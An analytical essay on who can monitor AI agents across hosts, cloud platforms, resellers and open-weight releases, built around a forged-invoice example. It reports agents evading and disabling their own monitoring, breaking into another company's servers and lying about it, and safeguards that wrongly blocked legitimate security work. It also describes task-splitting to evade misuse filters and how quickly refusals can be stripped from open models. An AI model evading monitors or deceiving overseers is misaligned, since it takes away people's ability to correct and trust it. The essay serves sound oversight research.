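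Suppose criminals discover that certain wording hidden in an invoice makes AI purchasing agents ignore their spending limits. A hosting company can add the wording to its filter once, and the filter will check every customer's requests for it from then on. If thousands of firms run their own copies of a model, each has to hear about the trick, get a fix, test it with its own software and install it. Some will do this late or not at all.

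The host is also likely to notice the trick sooner, because its customers might receive hundreds of such invoices between them and the wholesaler only one. The same advantage applies to more serious threats. Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources, whereas an AI company can spot people using its models to develop weapons.

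A single host can also spread the cost of monitoring, and the work of its experts, over all its customers. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about that cost and about the shortage of qualified experts. By contrast, Stein and colleagues expect that usage data will be difficult to collect at scale when many small companies and individuals run open-weight models on their own hardware.

Central monitoring takes the least work, though, only for problems that look much the same for every customer, such as malware or instructions for a known weapon. Rao and colleagues found that much monitoring depends on the particular use, and attendees said that differences between uses made it hard to build common tools. Detecting the changed account number depends on the particular use. The wholesaler has the supplier's correct number on file and can compare the two with little effort. The host would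 need a copy of that file or would have to reconstruct it from past payments. The bank may be better placed than either to notice that several businesses have just started paying the same new account.

A mistake in a host's safeguards also affects all its customers at once. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model repository. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, the models' safeguards wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A host's customer has to ask the host to loosen a filter, while a firm running its own model can do so itself.

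A host may not want to pay for monitoring even where it can monitor most cheaply. Attendees at the NIST workshops said that customers see little reason to pay extra for monitoring, and that AI companies feel pressure to move fast and have few incentives to report incidents. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. These points give reason to doubt that hosts will monitor unprompted, but the case for making monitoring a duty still holds, because duties are most useful where a party could prevent harm cheaply but has little reason to.

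### When a company's own monitoring fails

Users can get past a monitor by dividing up their work. In one case from Anthropic's report, an Iranian operator used free accounts across 16 single-person organisations to build malware and a phishing site aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less effective when the operator split the project into small web-development jobs and spread them over later sessions.

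Monitoring has also failed on companies' own agents. In the incident that reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were operating under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. The company later admitted that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response" (ITPro, *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents doing routine work had weakened its safety monitoring, and that one of the agents falsely denied it.

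These failures happened inside one of the best-resourced AI companies, so there is little reason to expect a small inference host to do better. But the agents involved were working for OpenAI itself, and some had access to its monitoring software, which a customer's agent would not normally have. The failures therefore don't show how often a host misses misuse by its customers.

Defenders of the four-premise argument can reply that an imperfect monitor still catches more than no monitor. Anthropic's cases support this. The chikungunya platform was discovered because a classifier blocked one request, and stopping nine out of ten openly malicious requests is much better than stopping none. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no host could have blocked the request or investigated it.

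The reply is weaker if people trust the monitor too much. One workshop attendee warned that organisations without enough AI expertise could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence." Suppose the wholesaler stops checking suppliers' account numbers because it believes the host is watching its payments. If the host's monitor only flags unusually large sums, the wholesaler is less safe than it would have been with no monitoring. An imperfect monitor helps only if the people relying on it know roughly what it misses and keep up their other checks.

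### Who checks the host

Under the four-premise argument, a company that uses its own models internally would mainly be overseeing itself. Internal use deserves particular attention because a company's own agents can have unusual access. AiNews reports that OpenAI gave its internal coding agents top priority for monitoring because they can reach some of its internal systems and read the documentation and code for their own safeguards.

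A company that finds a problem may also keep quiet about it. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could do this because the agents had left traces on someone else's website, and they could not have reconstructed activity that stayed on OpenAI's servers.

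The biology cases prompted a similar objection from Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI. He told Common Dreams that the public was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Anthropic can't answer that objection with its own report, because it chose what to include.

Outside evaluators can examine some of what a company sees if it gives them access to its systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that agents used inside AI companies would act against their developers' wishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. Companies could ask for redactions, but METR stated that, except where the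 report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason than the companies to play down what it found.

Evaluators can also examine a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text, and promised another if the final version differed in ways that affected its opinion. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.

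The most direct way to test a monitor is to try to get past it. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Readers of a company's threat report could not have discovered these, because the report covers only what the monitors caught.

This kind of scrutiny is limited. Evaluators depend on the company for access, and workshop attendees told NIST that outside evaluations are often "one-off events." METR's pilot covered only 16 February to 16 March 2026 and assessed the companies' own agents, not how well the companies monitor their customers. All four participants train their own frontier models, so if the wholesaler rents an open-weight model from a small inference host, METR's findings don't show how carefully that host checks what passes through its servers.

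## When several companies stand between developer and user

The argument for making the hosting company responsible depends on one company seeing what goes into an AI system and what comes out. That is roughly true when a developer runs its own agent product. But many businesses buy a model through a reseller, build their own product on it, or connect it to agent software that someone else wrote. The AI Agent Index found that most of the 30 products it covers run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models with other software on top, and concluded that in such a chain "no single entity bears clear responsibility." What each company can see depends on where the model runs and what the contracts allow.

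### A closed model sold through a cloud platform

In arrangement 2 the wholesaler rents a closed model from a cloud platform and runs the agent software itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS, it copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer can't enter, so the developer has no access to the logs or to customers' prompts.

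In June 2026, new terms required customers who wanted to use two of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. By October, AWS had stopped sharing customers' content with developers and was reviewing it in-house, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read whatever a classifier flags. It keeps only flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and normally keeps no prompts or outputs for Claude Opus 4.8.

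According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, the company logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days when customers use Claude Fable or Mythos, or OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra or Luna. Google and the model's developer both run automated checks on the logs. Customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share their data with Anthropic.

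On Microsoft's platform, Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, and it processes the prompts itself. Microsoft handles sign-in, billing and the API, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. So Anthropic is the deployer, although a customer might think otherwise from the contract and bill. Microsoft processes the prompts for other models that it hosts from its catalogue, and doesn't share them.

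If the wholesaler used Fable 5, AWS could review the suppliers' emails on one platform, Google and Anthropic could on another, and Anthropic could on a third. The wholesaler would have chosen who could review them when it picked a cloud company, perhaps on price.

Some customers want zero data retention, under which the company running the model stores neither the prompt nor the reply once it has answered. In June Anthropic ruled this out by default for its most capable models on every platform and required records to be kept for at least 30 days. In September it exempted eligible customers while it prepared a different arrangement, and AWS lists the exemption as ending on 31 December 2026. On AWS, Anthropic decides who may have zero retention for Claude, and Google also needs the developer's approval to grant it. A developer can therefore control how long a cloud platform keeps records that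 the developer may be unable to read.

Monitoring can be weaker when a provider retains and reviews fewer prompts and outputs. Microsoft checks prompts and outputs for harmful content and signs of abuse on the models it sells directly, but lets some large customers apply to change the abuse monitoring. It warns that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews the flagged material.

### A business's own product on an API

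BBVA's assistant, Blue, adds the bank's customers as another party. BBVA knows who they are, and its software determines what text reaches the model. The company running the model sees that text but may know only that it came from BBVA. As with the wholesaler's agent, that company sees the result of a tool call, such as an account balance, only if the bank's software sends it back to the model.

If a Blue user sent an abusive message, the host could block it but would have to rely on BBVA to identify the person. AWS makes this division explicit for Bedrock, where the business is responsible for what its users enter and what the model generates. When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the business for an explanation and may suspend access if the business doesn't reply. One abusive user could therefore cause everyone else to lose access, as with the shared assistant Ezra.

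A business can also buy access to a model through a cloud platform. Two companies then stand between the developer and the user, and the developer may see neither the messages nor the name of the business.

### Open-source agent software on the user's own computer

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers while a company elsewhere hosts the model. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, cite its popularity as a sign that AI is moving from assisting people towards acting on its own. It was their opening example at a three-day workshop in Valencia, where 30 experts discussed the risks of agents.

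In this setup, the program sends the host the task and whatever context the model needs. The model replies with a next step, such as opening a file or sending a message, and the program carries it out on the user's computer. The program then sends back the result and asks for another step. The host can read everything in this exchange and can stop replying, but it can't see files the program never sends or undo a step the program has already taken.

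The people who wrote the software don't run it, so they don't know who is using it or for what unless it sends them that information. The user can also switch to another company's model halfway through a task, so each host has only part of the conversation.

| Chain | Prompts and replies | Tool calls | Who the user is | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through a cloud platform | The customer and whoever runs the model; sometimes the developer or reseller too | The customer sees them carried out; the host sees the model's requests and any results sent back | The platform knows the account holder; the developer may not | The customer and the services its agent uses |
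| Business's own product on an API | The business and the model's host | The business sees them carried out; the host sees requests and returned results | The business knows its customers; the host knows the business | The business, its customers and outside services |
| Open-source agent on the user's computer | The user and the model's host | The user's computer can record them all; the host sees requests and returned results | The host knows the account holder; the software's authors usually know nobody | The user and outside services |

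### Tasks split among several companies

Suppose the wholesaler uses a cheap open-weight model on an inference host to read invoices, and a stronger closed model on Bedrock to make payments. The inference host receives the forged invoice but never learns that anyone paid it. AWS receives the instruction to pay an account but not the email that the account number came from. Each request looks like ordinary office work. Only the wholesaler's software handles both, so only the wholesaler can easily connect them.

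People who want to misuse AI can split tasks on purpose, as the Iranian operator building malware did with Claude. Even a company that receives all the pieces may miss the connection if it checks each message and then deletes it. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as Anthropic's reason for keeping data for 30 days. The most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, so Anthropic's monitors need stored data to compare.

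The best-documented example concerns distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic points out that such a prompt looks harmless on its own, but not when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

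Anthropic competes with all three companies and chose what to publish, but it gave specific grounds for its attributions. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The accounts were spread over Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. Where a platform withholds prompts from the developer, as AWS does, each company sees only the traffic on its own service, and so only part of the pattern. Anthropic's partners had seen some of the same people on their own platforms, which helped to confirm the attributions. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud platforms and authorities. This discloses much less customer data than pooling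 prompts would, but it works only if someone has already recognised part of the pattern.

### Resold access and false accounts

A cloud platform resells a model with the developer's agreement and has a contract with the customer. Unauthorised resellers have neither. They collect accounts, give customers their own keys and forward the customers' requests through a relay server. The developer sees the relay and the account, but not who wrote the prompt or where that person is. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models in this way.

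The relay trade is large. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, a count that later passed 80,000. No hosting provider had more than about 11% of the first 10,867, so no single provider could shut the trade down. Seventeen relays had sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API. This might have been large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the traffic, so they couldn't tell what it was for.

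Team Cymru and the AI companies each had information the other lacked. Team Cymru could see that thousands of addresses in China and Hong Kong were connecting to the relays, while the AI companies could read the prompts. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected companies, which could then look for prompts from those addresses.

The operator of a relay may see both a request and who sent it. The latest version of one popular program for running relays includes user accounts, billing for each user and a tool for auditing prompts. The operator, whom customers pay to keep them hidden, is therefore the party best placed to connect a request with the person behind it.

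Checking customers' identities helps less than one might expect, because a check shows that a real person agreed to open an account but not that the same person will use it. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed people in Indonesia who opened accounts and completed identity checks for brokers. One earned about a dollar and never learned who would use the account. Some checks included a face scan, which a real person passed.

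Resold access has also turned up in cyberattacks. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attackers who use AI agents. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that the cost of attacks is falling because hacking tools are widely available and attackers have "combined [them] with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The quote groups open models with resellers, so it doesn't show how many attackers used resold access.

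Buyers of access can also be deceived. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial APIs advertised as offering well-known models. One drew on more than 54 suppliers, some of undisclosed origin, and labelled some options as distilled or of reduced capability. If the wholesaler bought cheap access from such a service, it might not know which model was processing its invoices or who else was reading them.

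### What a business needs from its supplier

A wholesaler with a legitimate supplier is still responsible for an agent whose work it can't fully see. The supplier expects to be paid and won't accept as an excuse that another company trained the model. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act and procedures to follow. But a supervisor may see only the agent's final output when the mistake happened in an earlier tool call and another company controls the logs.

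For some models on Bedrock, AWS may keep data for safety review, and the customer can't retrieve that data through the API. If AWS emails a warning to an address that nobody at the wholesaler reads, it can suspend the purchasing agent because nobody replied. The terms can also change quickly. A business that had promised its customers that their data would stay within AWS couldn't have used Fable 5 on Bedrock in June without breaking the promise, but could have by October.

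*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) points out that a model's developer may also lack information about a customer's contracts, the status of the other party to a deal or who has to approve it. Wang concludes that developers should keep strong authority over dangerous capabilities, but that the organisation that bears the consequences should have the final say on a particular action. The paper also promotes Wang's own system for recording and approving agents' actions, so Wang has a stake in the conclusion.

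Wang's argument is convincing for the supplier payment, because the wholesaler knows which suppliers it deals with and can telephone them. But the right to decide is not much use to a business that can't find out what its agent did, and a small wholesaler may have no one who could interpret the logs even if it got them.

### Contract terms that would help

A business can ask for some of the missing information in its contract. The most useful term would give it a copy of whatever its supplier records about its use of the model. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would partly provide this. Customers could keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems searched a rolling window of it for serious misuse. Alerts would go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee would need to read the data. OpenAI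 had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

Sending alerts to the customer works well if an employee is misusing the system or someone has stolen a key, but it would work badly if the customer itself were responsible for the misuse, because the alert would tip it off. Presumably that is one reason Anthropic offers the arrangement only to eligible customers.

The wholesaler would need a few other terms:

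- After an incident, the supplier preserves the relevant records on request, since a loss can take longer than 30 days to come to light.
- Warnings go to a named person and identify the request that caused them. Except in an emergency, that person has time to answer before the supplier suspends the service.
- The supplier gives notice before it replaces a model, changes a safeguard or alters how long it keeps data.
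- A reseller states who runs the model and who can read the prompts, and obtains from the developer whatever information it has promised the customer.
- Each request carries a reference number that the wholesaler and its suppliers all record, so that an investigator can match their logs.

These terms burden the supplier, and a small customer has little power to insist on them. Anthropic designed its safeguards with more than 100 customers, and talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The wholesaler will probably have to accept the resulting standard terms, unless the law entitles it to more. A contract also can't bind a relay operator or a fraudster who isn't party to it.

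### The forged invoice in arrangement 2

The cloud platform received the text of the forged invoice and the payment request that the model wrote, but it had no list of suppliers' account numbers to check them against. Its abuse checks look mainly for customers who misuse the model, and here the customer was the victim. AWS also describes its checks on retained traffic as offline, so they wouldn't delay a payment even if they detected something odd. On Bedrock, the developer wouldn't have seen the invoice. On Google Cloud or Foundry, it would have had the same text as the platform, and it would also have lacked the supplier list.

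The wholesaler's software sat between the model and the bank, so it could have checked the account number against the one on file. It could also have included the number on file in the prompt, so that the model could detect a mismatch. The first method is safer because the comparison doesn't depend on the model's judgment or on anything the fraudster wrote in the invoice. If the wholesaler did neither, only the bank was left to question a payment to a new account.

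The wholesaler's software could also have kept the most useful log, recording the email, the model's request and the bank's reply together. Without that log, the chance of reconstructing the payment would have depended on which model the wholesaler had rented. With Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, AWS would normally have kept nothing. With Fable 5, AWS would have kept the prompts for up to 30 days. The wholesaler learned of the loss weeks later, so it might have had only a few days left to ask for them.

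## What open release takes away and what it leaves

In arrangement 4, the wholesaler downloads an open model's weights and runs the model on its own machines. The forged invoice never reaches the developer, which may not know that the wholesaler exists. Some people conclude that oversight ends when a developer publishes a model's weights. They argue that the developer can no longer watch, correct or withdraw the model, that anyone can remove its safeguards, and that nobody takes the developer's place.

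There is strong evidence that the developer loses control of a model after open release and that most safeguards are easy to remove. This evidence shows that the developer's oversight ends, but whether all oversight ends depends on who else can see what the model does, beginning with whoever runs it.

### What the developer can no longer do

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identify five properties that set open models apart from closed ones. More people can access them, and users can change them more thoroughly and run and adapt them locally, without sending data to anyone. The developer can't take back downloaded copies, and it can't monitor or moderate how people use them. Some of these researchers worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so the last two points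 come partly from people with ties to open models.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) says that a developer loses all of a host's powers, such as limiting requests and updating safeguards, over any copy of its model that someone downloads. A developer that also sells hosted access to an open model keeps these powers over its hosted customers, but a customer it bans can download the weights and keep using the model.

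In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made people who had already downloaded the model switch to it.

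Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models also generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their products.

How much the loss matters depends on the harm. A developer would probably have missed the forged invoice anyway, but one that hosts its model can catch misuse that shows up only across many conversations. If the dating-app studio that Anthropic caught had run an open model on its own machines, the model's developer would have had no conversations to compare.

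### How easily the safeguards come off

A developer can put filters around a model, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or keep dangerous knowledge out of its training.

Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues think developers should publish them along with the weights because they help honest users, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

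Refusals are harder to avoid because they are part of what the model learned, but someone who holds the weights can still change how the model responds. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. Another is abliteration, which alters the model directly so that it stops refusing.

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and the AI safety group Alice tested how much skill it takes to remove a model's protections. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. Altered models then responded to requests involving weapons, malware and child exploitation. The software's creator told the *Financial Times* that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been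 downloaded 13 million times. The creator also claimed to have removed the protections from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own carefully before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said Meta does not release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it has found sufficient mitigations.

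The test shows that refusals can be removed quickly, but not how much the answers would help a criminal who already has a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older technology. In 2024 they looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly hadn't measured it. That lack of evidence is less reassuring now. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI has outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse.

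The *Financial Times* result also fits earlier research. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also erode a model's safety training. The wholesaler could therefore weaken its model's refusals by accident if it trained the model on old invoices to help it read them.

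Closed models can lose their protections too. Researchers have removed a closed model's refusals through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain argue that a closed model's provider can detect such an attack and withdraw the altered model, while the developer of an open model can do neither.

Some researchers are trying to make refusals harder to remove, or to make models forget dangerous knowledge in a way that lasts. Their own papers often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, a step being one small update to the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even if a defence survived thousands of steps, an attacker might need only a few minutes and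 tens of dollars to break it.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, because fine-tuning can't easily teach a model what it never learned. Bengio and colleagues call this the hardest safeguard to remove at present. In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. But a different team found that filtering had not worked for gpt-oss, and it is unclear how to remove knowledge that attackers and defenders both need, as in computer security. A model trained without material on biological weapons can still answer questions about them if someone gives it the right textbook, and an agent with web access can look for one.

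Filtering would do nothing for the wholesaler. Paying a supplier requires no dangerous knowledge, so there was nothing to leave out.

### Seeing inside a model and seeing how people use it

Open weights hide how people use a model, but they make the model itself much easier to study. Outside researchers can look at its internal activity, try the attacks a criminal would try, and check whether it behaves as its developer says, and some of this is impossible through an API. They can also repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, which they can't do after a company retires a closed one. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated how people behave online, including their toxic remarks, and needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed those remarks.

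This scrutiny is a form of accountability that doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. But most developers of open models keep their training data private, so outsiders often can't trace where a bias came from. Somebody also needs the time and skill to examine the model. And examining it doesn't provide information about who is using it or for what, which is what Chan and colleagues mean by visibility.

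People who run open models themselves can also keep their data on their own computers. A hospital can do this with patient records. The wholesaler's prices, suppliers' bank details and email stay in its own building, and no cloud company keeps a copy for 30 days.

The wholesaler can also record every prompt, reply and payment request and keep the records for years, regardless of a cloud platform's retention rules. So running a model locally can improve oversight when the user is honest and competent, although no one else takes part in it.

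Open models also reduce dependence on a few companies. A closed developer decides alone what its model will and won't do, and it can change its terms or suspend a customer. Users can adapt open models to languages and trades that large companies neglect. If thousands of businesses build on one closed model, they can all fail in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which created widespread security risks because so many computers used Intel and ARM-based processors. Open models have the same weakness when many products derive from one popular release and inherit its flaws.

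### Tracing a model after its release

Once a model's weights are public, developers and researchers still have several ways to learn where it has gone, but each gives only partial information.

| Method | How it works | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage tracing | Researchers compare weights to work out which model descends from which | The family tree of models that people have shared | Needs access to the weights, so it misses private copies |
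| Watermarks in the weights | The developer plants an unusual behaviour or a faint pattern of noise | That a copy came from a particular model | Someone can remove the mark with effort, and a more durable mark is harder to hide |
| Watching public derivatives | The developer or others check what people upload to repositories | Which altered versions are in circulation | Counts uploads, not uses |
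| Feedback channels | Users report faults, and companies share incidents and warnings | Problems that honest users notice | People who misuse a model have no reason to report it |

Methods for tracing which model another was derived from have become quite capable. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who reconstructed a family tree of models from their weights alone, and others who developed statistical tests of whether two models had been trained independently. Watermarks in the weights last longer than those that separate software adds during text generation, because a user can switch the software off.

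Public derivatives are the easiest thing to check. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". This shows that models with their refusals removed are easy to find, but not how many people use them or why.

Tse and colleagues suggest that abuse of comparable closed models, which their hosts can see, may also give indirect evidence of how people are misusing open ones. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open models. They accept that none of these techniques closes the gap, though the techniques can reveal some kinds of misuse.

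Even a perfect watermark would not have identified the fraudster in the wholesaler's case. If the fraudster wrote the email with an open model, an investigator could learn from the watermark which model it was, but anyone could have downloaded that model.

### Why licence terms fade

A developer that can't watch its model can still forbid uses such as surveillance or weapons work, either in the licence or in a separate acceptable-use policy. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 425 stated a licence but only 106 had a use policy.

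About 61% of the models had permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone use, change and pass on the work for almost any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, doesn't allow them to exclude particular fields of use. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 and separately publishes a list of banned uses is therefore trying to prohibit uses that the licence allows. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a list binds people who never agreed to it, and give the example of Alibaba, whose usage policy for its Qwen models does not appear in the models' documentation or licences. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

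Clear terms also get lost as people modify a model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2.14 million public Hugging Face repositories and found just over a million links between a model and one made from it. They then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, so four steps cut it to roughly an eighth. After one step, an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied to 38% of the models. That share varied over the next few steps, then dropped to 26% after six and 9% after seven.

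Terms tend to get lost as people modify and share a model, because they are separate from its weights. The model's abilities are in the weights and largely survive when someone fine-tunes the model, merges it with another or compresses it to run on a smaller machine. The terms are text on a web page, and everyone who uploads a new version has to copy them. Suppose the wholesaler downloads a model that was fine-tuned to read invoices, then merged with another model, then compressed. Someone may have left out the terms at any of those three steps.

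Licence terms carry over better in ordinary software. A Python package usually lists the packages it needs in machine-readable form, so anyone can trace the chain back. Xu and colleagues found that licences in the main Python repository became less strict over the first two steps and then levelled off. The comparison is rough because they measured how strict the licences were, not whether use restrictions survived.

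After seven steps, the public evidence of the legal duties disappears, but the duties themselves remain, as Xu and colleagues stress. They also simulated some remedies. If Hugging Face had automatically copied terms from parent to child, the seven-step limit would not have moved until the copying covered more than half of the models with missing terms, because many families have no stated terms to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence would have worked better, moving the limit to almost 20 steps on average at 75% enforcement. Still, better labels mainly help people who intend to follow the rules.

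### Testing first and releasing in stages

Since a developer can't recall published weights, it has to check the model before release. Tse and colleagues propose that developers consider where people might run a model, who might misuse it, what it could do after tampering, and how much harm society could absorb. The developer would then publish the weights, restrict or stage the release, or suspend it. They recommend stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones, because an open model should be judged by the most dangerous version a capable attacker could make from it.

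Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is an example of a staged release. Citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, the company first had vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and other preparations.

During the earlier stages, the developer can watch how people use the model and change the safeguards. Once the last stage begins, it can do neither, so it can't protect the released model against an attack method that someone discovers a month later. Three of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, and they don't say whether the stages uncovered a problem or changed the company's plans. The release shows that a company competing on open models is willing to wait, but not how much the wait improved safety.

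Few developers test their open models in proportion to the risk. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the report's evaluation criteria, and most met none.

One demanding test of an open model is to tamper with it as an attacker would. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other leading open models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that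 publishing gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities available from open models, and published it.

### How much AI use has moved out of sight

Losing the developer's oversight matters less if most of the important AI use still goes through companies that host closed models. In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected a substantial fraction of agents to run through deployers, partly because the most capable models were available only through them.

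Open models have since come closer to the best closed models. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that they trailed by six months to a year. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated the gap at three to 12 months, depending on the ability measured. Anyone who wants the best model still generally has to use it through a company that hosts it, but an open model of similar ability may be released within a few months.

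That supports a weaker form of the 2024 claim. The most capable agents are probably still accessed through deployers, because their models are, but that doesn't mean most agents are. The wholesaler's agent has to read invoices and fill in payment requests, and a model that was among the best a year ago may be good enough for that. For many ordinary jobs, a business no longer needs a closed model to get enough capability.

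A business that chooses an open model can run it on its own machines, on rented servers or through an inference host. Kapoor and colleagues describe these three options but don't estimate how common each is. The split is hard to measure because private copies don't send usage data to anyone. Download figures don't show it either, since a host might download a model once and serve thousands of customers, while a hobbyist might download it several times and never use it. Xu and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that about 55% of commercially available foundation models had open weights in April 2025, but this is a share of the models on offer, not of usage.

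Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Those models probably run mostly on the servers of inference hosts, cloud companies and large organisations, while smaller ones run on all sorts of machines. If so, much of the use of the strongest open models still passes through a company's servers, though often not the developer's. A developer could ask a host to monitor for certain kinds of misuse, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, because the host knows which models it runs.

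### The dispute of July 2026

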